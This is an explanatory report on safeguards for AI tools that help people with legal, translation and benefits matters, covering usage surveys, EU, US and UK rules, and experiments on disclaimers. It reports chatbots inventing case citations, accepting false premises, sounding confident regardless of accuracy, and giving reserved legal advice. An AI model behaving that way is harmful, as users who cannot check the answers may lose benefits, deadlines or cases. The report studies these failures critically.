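# Safeguards for AI tools that help people with law, translation and public services: disclaimers, explanations and human review

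## What are AI mediators, and why can users seldom check them?

An AI mediator is an artificial intelligence tool that stands between a person and a legal, linguistic or administrative system and helps them deal with it. Examples include a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT when a tenant asks it about an eviction notice, a program that translates a birth certificate for a government office, and software that reads a benefit claim and sorts it for a caseworker. The term does not refer to mediating disputes. Many of these tools now run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to write fluent replies to almost any request.

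People use these tools in three arrangements, which differ in who sees the output before it has consequences. In the simplest, a member of the public asks the tool directly, and no professional sees the reply first. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), from the British legal charity JUSTICE, includes a message from a chatbot user who wrote that a landlord was claiming the whole deposit and asked what to do. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, notes in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* that a solicitor's client has professional oversight and a complaints process, while someone using an AI legal tool directly may have neither.

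In the second arrangement, an adviser uses the tool for a client. For instance, a caseworker at a refugee charity might machine-translate a client's statement before writing to the authorities on the client's behalf. The caseworker knows the procedure, but the two may not read each other's languages.

In the third, an official uses the tool to process a case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives a hypothetical example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A system reviews the documents in a welfare claim and should hand the case to a person when, for example, income records conflict with the income the claimant declared. In this arrangement, the person with the most at stake never sees the tool's output and may not know that a tool was used.

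### How the answers go wrong

The best-known error is hallucination, in which a chatbot may cite a court case, statute or telephone hotline that does not exist, in the same even tone it uses for real ones. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the AI rules written by New York's courts and bar associations, cites a database that has logged more than 2,293 such incidents. It also cites tests in which general-purpose models answered 58 to 82% of case-law queries incorrectly, and commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17 to 33%. Journals published those tests in 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the figures are a poor guide to today's error rates.

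Omissions are harder to notice. A chatbot may correctly tell a claimant that a benefit is closed to people with savings above a certain limit, but leave out that one kind of compensation payment does not count towards the limit. The claimant then loses the benefit even though everything in the answer is true. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, which appear in the output and which a reader can check against the record, from errors of omission, which the output does not reveal. To find a missing exception, the reader has to redo the research from the start.

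Law also changes, and a tool that has not been updated begins to give wrong answers when a legislature amends a statute or a higher court overrules a case. Tools can also apply the law of the wrong jurisdiction. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative*, which collects reports of problems with AI legal help, asks for examples of this error, as well as invented authorities and oversimplified answers that leave out a key caution. Official services make mistakes too, as when New York City's MyCity chatbot misstated the law to business owners.

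A translation program may drop a negation, turn "may" into "must", or translate a technical term in its everyday sense, and the result will usually still read smoothly. Such errors have appeared in asylum claims. The Stanford lab, introducing work by the language-access specialist Cristina Llop, says machine translation is impressively accurate in general contexts but calls its effectiveness in legal settings questionable.

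### Needing the tool and being unable to check it

People turn to AI mediators because they lack certain knowledge, and the same lack stops them from checking what the tools produce. Someone who could judge whether an answer about housing law is right would, in most cases, not have needed to ask, and someone who can read both languages has little use for a translation. By contrast, a programmer who uses a coding assistant can run the code and see whether it works.

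Lawyers are only partly better placed to check the output. They can look up a citation in a commercial legal database, which few members of the public subscribe to, but finding an omission takes them as much effort as it takes anyone else. Williams describes a "verification-value paradox", in which checking uses up most of the time the tool saved.

The answer itself also gives users little help in checking it. Williams cites research showing that models tend to accept a false premise in a question instead of correcting it, and that the confidence they express does not track their accuracy. Both tendencies affect lay users most, because they are the most likely to misunderstand their own position and to have only the tone of the reply to judge it by. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) report an earlier finding that people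 are more likely to place too much trust in an automated system when its work is harder to verify.

This argument rests mostly on the nature of the task. Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can assess the quality of AI-written legal text, so nobody yet knows how often they fail to do so.

### How many people use them

About half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The best figures for legal problems come from a survey that JUSTICE ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of the 3,287 people surveyed had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those, or 16.3%, had used a chatbot for help, information or advice about it.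 The share among people with a recent problem was 26% for 18- to 24-year-olds and 10% for those aged 55 to 64. The researchers matched their sample to the population by age, gender and ethnicity, but recruited it through Prolific, an online survey panel. People who answer surveys online are probably more at ease with chatbots than other people, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

Seventy-seven of the 233 also shared their conversations. They had asked about deposits, dismissal, faulty goods and debt, and had used the chatbot to draft complaints. One pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Only 6% of chatbot users in the survey had relied on the chatbot alone, and on average they used 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Most therefore had something to compare the answer with. But chatbot users were less likely than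 others to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), and a relative or a search engine will not reliably point out an exception that the chatbot left out. JUSTICE did not assess whether the chatbots' replies were right.

Advisers and officials have started using AI too. Williams cites a 2024 survey in Illinois in which 90% of legal aid professionals reported little or no use of AI; a year later, 74% reported using it. In another survey, of the 112 US federal judges who responded, more than 60% used at least one AI tool and 30% used AI for legal research.

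American court records provide evidence of what people did that doesn't depend on their memory. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, people without lawyers accounted for about 11% of cases. The share was still 11.4% in the 2023 fiscal year, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to sue, and it was concentrated in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts. The share hardly changed in patent and securities cases. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.33% to 16.94%. The two results agree closely,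 but they are hardly independent because both rely largely on the same federal database.

A before-and-after comparison can show that filings departed from their old pattern, and when, but not why. Everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no comparison group without them, and both papers present their findings as descriptive. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other causes: rising household debt, and the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025. These would increase filings in much the same fields as chatbots would, so the concentration that Shah and Levy found can't distinguish between the explanations. The share began to climb before 2025, which fits the spread of chatbots somewhat better than the retreat from enforcement, but debt was also rising then.

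For more direct evidence, both papers examined the text of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector over 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The sample over-represents lawyers' complaints, so the 18% is not a rate of AI use among people without lawyers, although the Georgetown response treats it as one. The response also objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for the detector's accuracy did not cover legal text. The single false alarm among the 800 older complaints largely answers that objection, but it is weaker evidence of the detector's accuracy on self-represented people's writing, because the sample contains little of it.

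Cohen-Sasson studied only self-represented plaintiffs, using 12,842 complaints from two broad categories of case. The method scored each complaint on three features associated with AI prose: even sentence length, a varied vocabulary, and words that language models overuse. Some people already wrote that way before 2022, so the useful figure is the increase over the pre-2022 level. That increase was 13.9% of freely written complaints and 4.3% of those on standard court forms. The scores cannot prove that any one plaintiff used AI, and they miss people who asked a chatbot for advice but wrote the complaint themselves.

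The flagged complaints cited more law than other freely written complaints from the same period, with a median of 6.01 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.40. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. The AI tools may not have caused this difference, because people with weaker claims may be more likely to use them. Still, a plaintiff who took the citations as a sign of a strong case would have been misled.

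### Where the safeguards come in

Three safeguards recur in guidance on these tools, and each should stop an error at a different point. A disclaimer is a notice that the answer comes from AI, may be wrong, or is not professional advice. It is meant to prompt users to check the answer elsewhere before they act on it. An explanation gives reasons for the answer, which may be a rule, a cited source, or the model's own account of its reasoning. It should help users judge the answer by giving them something narrower to check, such as whether the cited page says what the tool claims. In human review, a person, often called a human in the loop, checks the output before it takes effect. The EDPS regards this as the critical stage, because a reviewer can still intervene before anyone suffers harm.

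Developers can also set scope limits before the tool writes anything, restricting the questions it will answer or the sources it may use. Retrieval-augmented generation is a common way to base answers on chosen sources. The developer collects documents, such as a government's current guidance on benefits. The system searches them for passages relevant to the user's question and gives those passages to the model with the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. This makes the model less likely to invent information, and updating the documents can update the answers. The search may still miss a page that contains an exception to a rule, and the model may misread the passages it receives.

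Whether any safeguard helps depends on what people then do with the answers. Researchers separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, point out that a person may not trust a system highly and still have to rely on it, which must be a common position for someone with a court date and no lawyer. Overreliance means accepting an answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right:

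| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | 76 (appropriate) | 4 (underreliance) | 80 |
| **Answer is wrong** | 14 (overreliance) | 6 (appropriate) | 20 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

This user handles 82 answers well. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would handle 80 well, so the total is a poor measure of whether the user is checking anything. The rows are more informative, because they show that the user accepts 95% of the right answers but catches only 30% of the wrong ones. If a warning made the user half as likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, overreliance would fall from 14 cases to 7, but underreliance would rise from 4 to 42. A safeguard should help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and making them more suspicious of every answer does not do that.

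Many experiments measure reliance on AI by asking people to decide first and then showing them the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance as abandoning a correct first decision for wrong advice. This design assumes that users can make a first decision without the AI, which a person reading a translation from a language they do not know cannot do.

Reviewers with relevant knowledge can also show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

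Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one seldom do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), which concerns community health workers in India, treats overreliance as the more serious mistake. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and peers, while one who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That reasoning depends on the user having other sources of help. It applies well to a legal adviser with colleagues to ask, but much less well to a tenant who has nobody else to ask and misses a deadline after disbelieving a correct answer about it.

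## Which safeguards do laws and public bodies require?

Most of the legal duties in this field fall on organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, so the law gives the least protection to people who use a tool on their own. For example, many of these duties apply when a housing office uses AI to rank a tenant's application, but few apply when the same tenant asks a general-purpose chatbot about an eviction notice, because nobody is using the chatbot to make a decision about the tenant.

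### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and requires some others only to disclose that they are AI. It places no requirements on the rest. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, cites an estimate made during drafting that this last group would make up 85% of AI systems.

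Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. In public benefits, it covers systems that authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. In migration, it covers lie detectors, risk assessments of people entering the EU, and tools that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications, including by assessing whether the evidence is reliable. In justice, it covers tools that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. These entries cover tools used by or for authorities, so they don't cover a chatbot that a refugee charity or an applicant uses to prepare an asylum claim.

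Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, which the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. Systems that profile people do not qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market, and national authorities can ask to see them.

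The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these rules, and its help desk for the Act gives worked examples. Both are advisory and do not bind the courts. The Commission's *Essential Services* treats software that flags suspicious sickness-benefit claims as high-risk, even though a case handler then takes over, because a flag can delay or suspend a claim. Software that only identifies which office should assess a claim is outside the list of high-risk uses. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk, while one that looks up the claimant's age is exempt.

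The European Commission makes a similar distinction for asylum and court tools. Its *Migration, asylum and border control management* exempts a tool that highlights word-for-word differences between two statements, but not one that labels a difference as a credibility concern. A neutral summary of an interview is exempt, but not if it links the applicant's account to the legal test. In courts, the Commission does not class website chatbots that explain deadlines and required documents as high-risk. It exempts software that sorts incoming claims by type, but software that also recommends whether a claim is admissible loses the exemption, even if court staff later review the recommendation.

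Several of these exemptions depend on a person checking the tool's output. The Commission exempts tools that summarise medical reports for a benefit decision because the case handler must also review the relevant information in the reports. If a busy case handler reads only the summary, the decision will not take account of anything the summary omits, and the Act's oversight rules will still not apply to the tool.

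### What the Act requires, and from when

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. It requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets reviewers understand its limits, monitor it for malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. Reviewers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system, according to the text reprinted by the law firm activeMind.legal.

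Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them (text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that deployers must also tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them.

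As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet, so no benefits office in the EU has to meet the Act's human-oversight requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use before the new date, private operators need to comply only if they significantly change the system's design, and public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

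Lawmakers gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

The disclosure duties in Article 50 started on schedule, on 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. For generators already on the market, that duty began on 2 December 2026. Neither rule requires a warning that an answer may be wrong or is not professional advice, which a typical disclaimer also includes.

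Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output and that have legal or similarly significant effects (European Commission, *Article 86*). Someone who considers that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

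It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that Annex III already names the systems concerned, but the authority could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The authority's argument seems to fit the wording better, so relying on the right would be risky until a court settles the question or the classification rules apply.

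### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people some of these protections since May 2018. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits office will usually rely on an authorising law instead, and that law must contain suitable safeguards.

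The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an organisation can ask an employee to approve each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predicted whether people would repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have to give the applicant an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency could say that it had not made the decision.

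The same reasoning could apply to a caseworker who nearly always follows an AI recommendation. However, the case concerned a private contract, and the court did not say how often a person must depart from a score before the decision counts as their own.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that a company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A formula alone is not enough, but it may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information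 to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

The judgment largely confirmed an interpretation that lawyers had debated for years. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, quotes an earlier opinion by Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the court that people should be told both the method used and the reasons for the particular result.

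Article 86 of the AI Act covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR because it includes those a person makes with AI advice, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act left Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate package on data law.

### United States

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions. The main rules for federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It binds the agencies, but a later administration can replace it without a vote in Congress. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces it and its predecessor under President Biden to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. Both memoranda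 require agencies to follow minimum practices.

The duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. A system can still count as high-impact if a human reviews its output. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, detecting benefit fraud or assessing the risk posed by asylum applicants. An agency can rebut this presumption in writing but must publish a summary of its reasons.

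Agencies had until April 2026 to put seven practices in place for high-impact AI:

- They must test the system before using it. If they cannot inspect the model, they can send it queries and examine the replies.
- They must assess its likely effects, and an employee who did not help develop it must review the assessment.
- They must monitor the system for harmful effects once it is in use.
- They must train and assess the staff who operate it.
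- They must provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- They must offer people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
- They must give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

An agency that cannot comply must safely stop using the AI function. However, its chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and small, temporary pilots are exempt. None of the seven practices requires an agency to tell a claimant that AI played a part in a decision or to explain how. Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but a claimant would have to find the relevant entry and work out that it applied to their case. The memorandum does not cover state agencies, which run much of the American benefits system.

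State laws fill some of the gaps. California's SB 896, passed in 2024, applies when state agencies use generative AI to communicate with people about services and benefits. The agencies must disclose that they are using it and explain how to reach a human employee. Few binding rules address public-service chatbots so directly. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply to businesses, which must comply from 1 January 2027. For decisions on matters such as housing and employment, businesses must give people notice before use and an explanation on request. They must also let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business offers a human appeal.

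Colorado's AI law, SB 24-205, covers important decisions, including those about access to essential government services and legal services. As passed in 2024, it required notice, reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct the data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, lawmakers postponed its start to 30 June 2026 to allow time for revision, so these requirements may have changed.

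### United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions more freely, but stricter conditions apply if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". Under the Act, whether involvement is meaningful depends partly on the extent of profiling, and ministers may define the term further by regulation.

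Government guidance covers more tools. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) advises departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. Nobody can review each reply from a live chatbot before the user reads it, so the playbook recommends testing before launch, regular checks afterwards and a way for users to report problems. The playbook is only advice, but government policy, though not statute, requires central government departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly.

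### International guidance for courts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a non-binding ethical charter for AI in judicial systems in 2018. It recommends telling litigants in clear language whether AI is used to process their case, whether the result binds them, and that they have a right to legal advice and to go before a court. It also recommends that judges remain free to depart from the system's output. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published non-binding guidelines for courts and tribunals in 2025. Their principles include human oversight, explainability and auditability.

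The Council of Europe also opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. States that ratify it must provide remedies and procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights. They must also seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are interacting with AI. Each state chooses how to meet these obligations, so a litigant would normally have to rely on the national law that puts the treaty into effect.

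| Instrument and status | Disclosure | Explanation | Human review | Appeal | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**: binding, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Chatbots now; high-risk decisions from 2027 | AI's role and main elements of the decision; start date disputed | Competent, trained staff who can override | Complaint to a regulator | Required for high-risk systems |
| **GDPR**: binding, in force | Existence of solely automated decisions | Procedure and principles actually applied | On request, or as the authorising law provides | Right to contest, with the same limit | Impact assessment for high-risk data use |
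| **M-25-21**: binding on US federal agencies | Public inventory | None | Suitable oversight | When appropriate | Before and during use |
| **California SB 896**: binding on state agencies | AI notice on messages about services | None | Contact details for an employee | None | None for these messages |
| **California privacy regulations**: binding on businesses from January 2027 | Before use | On request | Depends on the exception used | One alternative to an opt-out | Risk assessment |
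| **Colorado SB 24-205**: 2024 text, since postponed | Before a decision | Reasons for refusal | On appeal, where feasible | Yes | Impact assessment |
| **UK 2025 Act**: binding, in force | Information about the decision | Information about the decision | On request | Right to contest | None specific to AI |
| **UK playbook**: advice | Be open about AI use | Advised | At the right stages | Advised | Before launch and in use |
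| **Council of Europe charter and UNESCO guidelines**: advice | Tell litigants about AI use | Advised | Judge keeps control | Access to a court | Audits advised |

### A benefits chatbot that also sorts claims

Suppose a benefits office in an EU country launches a chatbot in January 2027. It answers questions about housing benefit, accepts claims, translates any written in another language, and ranks claims for caseworkers by urgency and fraud risk.

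When a chatbot answers general questions, the office's main duty under the AI Act is to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The Commission puts question-and-answer chatbots for visa and asylum applicants outside the high-risk category, and a benefits chatbot that does the same job should be outside it too. The Act does not require the office to test these answers, cite sources for them or offer a human alternative.

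The legal position probably changes if the chatbot asks about someone's income and replies that they do not qualify, because it has then evaluated a person's eligibility, which is the use Annex III describes. But a claimant who believes the reply may never apply, and without an application there is no refusal to appeal and perhaps no decision to explain under Article 86.

Translation on its own is exempt because the Commission does not regard it as decisive for eligibility. OMB, by contrast, presumes that translation is high-impact when it is a principal basis for a decision and directly informs it. The EU's high-risk list does not cover sending a claim to the right regional office, but it does cover ranking claims by urgency or fraud risk, even if a caseworker makes every final decision. The office cannot avoid this by buying the functions as separate modules, because the Commission assesses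 their combined effect. Translations used in the ranking are likely to lose their exemption.

Because the office launched the system before December 2027, it would have until August 2030 to comply with the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changed the design after December 2027. An office that launched the same system in January 2028 would have to comply from the first day.

The GDPR would apply immediately. If a high fraud score stopped a payment automatically, Article 22 would cover the decision, and the office would need a law that authorised the decision and provided safeguards. If caseworkers could intervene but almost always followed the score, the claimant could cite *SCHUFA* to argue that Article 22 still applied. If they examined each file and regularly reached their own conclusions, Article 22 would probably not apply, although other GDPR rights would.

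A US federal agency running the same service would have to determine whether the ranking was a principal basis for its decisions. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision, so the agency could argue that caseworkers decide each case from its file and use the ranking only to order their work. That argument would be much harder to win in the EU, because the Commission's test is whether the ranking materially influences access to the benefit, including the timing of that access. A UK department would publish a record of both the chatbot and the ranking tool, but would owe claimants the new statutory safeguards only for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

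### How well a reviewer must perform

These instruments regulate the reviewer's training, powers and part in the decision, but none sets the share of wrong outputs a reviewer must catch. The AI Act comes closest to a numerical standard in its rule on remote biometric identification (such as facial recognition in a crowd), which requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't specify how accurate those people must be, and it has exceptions for policing and migration.

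California's privacy regulations count a human as involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the tool's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. M-25-21 requires periodic training and assessment of the people who operate high-impact AI, but lets each agency decide what they must be able to do.

The AI Act used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendment, organisations must only take measures to support that literacy, and the European Union states that they need not guarantee "any specific level" for any individual.

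A reviewer who accepted 70% of wrong outputs could therefore satisfy the wording of most of these rules, if they had completed the training and had the power to reject outputs. Providers of high-risk systems, by contrast, will have to declare how accurate the AI is.

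## Do disclaimers change what people do?

Many developers and public bodies warn users that a chatbot's answers may be wrong, although the EU's AI Act does not require this. Adding a warning costs almost nothing, and they hope it will limit their liability. New York City's MyCity chatbot carried one. Experiments so far give little reason to think that a general warning stops many people from following wrong advice. Warnings about a tool's particular weaknesses look more promising, though few researchers have tested them.

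### From seeing a warning to acting on it

A warning works only if the user notices it, understands it, judges that it applies to their decision, and then acts differently. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) takes this sequence from earlier research on warnings. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long they have to respond to an eviction notice. They may overlook the warning in small grey text under the chat box. They may read it but take it for a legal formality, or assume that it concerns harder questions than theirs. Or they may take it seriously and still follow the answer, because the advice centre is closed and they think the deadline is tomorrow.

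Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubt, checking and reliance in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle false answers from AI. Doubt (they call it "skepticism") means recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Checking means comparing the answer with another source, which people can do without finding the error. Reliance means letting the answer affect the decision. The tenant might doubt the answer and rely on it anyway, check it with a second chatbot that makes the same mistake, or reject a correct answer without checking anything.

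All 18 studies in the review's table examined whether people relied on the AI's output, six examined whether they checked it, and only two examined whether they doubted it. So when a warning has no effect on reliance, researchers usually cannot tell whether people missed the warning, dismissed it or had no way to act on it.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They describe a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a message about AI's unreliability lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims written by AI. Features that make checking easier, such as cited sources, had more dependable effects. The reviewers also point out that organisations that warn users about a tool often advertise it as reliable.

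### How often models attach a disclaimer

Whether an answer contains a disclaimer depends heavily on the model. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only when the answer stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety.

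Newer measurements suggest that disclaimers have not disappeared everywhere. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar disclaimer in 11% of the 35,055 answers that 41 models gave to mental health questions. Twenty-one of the models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. The researchers saw no clear pattern by developer or model generation. They asked only about mental health, a subject on which Sharma and colleagues had found more disclaimers than on most others, so the 11% does not show that disclaimers have become more common again since 2025.

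The models also included disclaimers more often when the person asking seemed to be a patient or relative (14% of answers) than when they seemed to be a clinician (6%), even though the cases were the same. If models treat legal questions in the same way, an adviser who writes in professional language will see fewer warnings than a client would.

Advice to see a professional is much more common than a disclaimer. An automated classifier found it in 85% of the mental health answers, although human coders who read a sample put the figure at 74%. For law, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with scenarios drawn from 65 court cases about people who gave legal help without a licence. The models recommended a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81.0% of answers, or 61.5% if only firm recommendations count. The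 rate for individual models ranged from 38.8% to 96.0%. In 22 of the 23 models, it was lower in the second reply than in the first, typically by about 13 percentage points.

Escher and colleagues conclude that newer models refer people to lawyers less often, but their evidence for this is weak. If there were no real trend, a decline at least this steep would appear by chance about 8 times in 100. They have much firmer evidence that newer models give more legal advice. Overall, 58.4% of answers contained advice or drafting that courts reserve for lawyers, and 81.0% recommended expert help. At least 39% of answers must therefore have done both, recommending a lawyer while giving the user a reason to think they could manage without one. The study examined only the answers, so it cannot show whether people followed the recommendation or relied on the advice.

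Developers' policies probably explain part of the change. In its 2023 written principles, Anthropic told its models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to "suggest asking a lawyer". The 2026 version instead compares the model to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released after the revision, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5, though the two models differ in other ways too.

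All these counts cover only the text that models write. They exclude any fixed notice that a product displays beside the chat, which is the kind of disclaimer most of the experiments have tested.

### What happened when people saw a general warning

*AI chatbots in public services* (2023), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), reports the trial closest to a real public service. BIT, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to public policy, asked 5,019 UK adults to solve a health problem and a rental problem using a mock government website. In the rental problem, a landlord wanted to raise the rent by 35% three months into a one-year tenancy, and participants had to work out whether the landlord could do this and how to respond. Some participants had only the web page, while the others also had a chatbot in one of four designs. Two of the designs filled the whole page, and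 only one of those two included a notice about the risks of AI.

Among people with no chatbot, 46% agreed that AI was trustworthy. Among people with the whole-page chatbot, 59% agreed, both with and without the notice, so the chatbot raised trust by 13 percentage points and the notice did not reduce it. With 975 people in the group without the notice and 914 in the other, the trial could have missed a difference of about four points, but probably not a much larger one. The notice also made almost no difference to people's confidence in their own answers (76% without it, 75% with it).

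However, BIT measured trust in AI in general, not reliance on a particular answer. It did not report how often people accepted a wrong reply. Only about half of the participants given a whole-page chatbot sent it a message, so many who saw the notice never got an answer from the AI.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested whether a disclaimer affected the decisions of 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three ambiguous cases and chose between two possible diagnoses for each. The researchers then showed them feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Half the students also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

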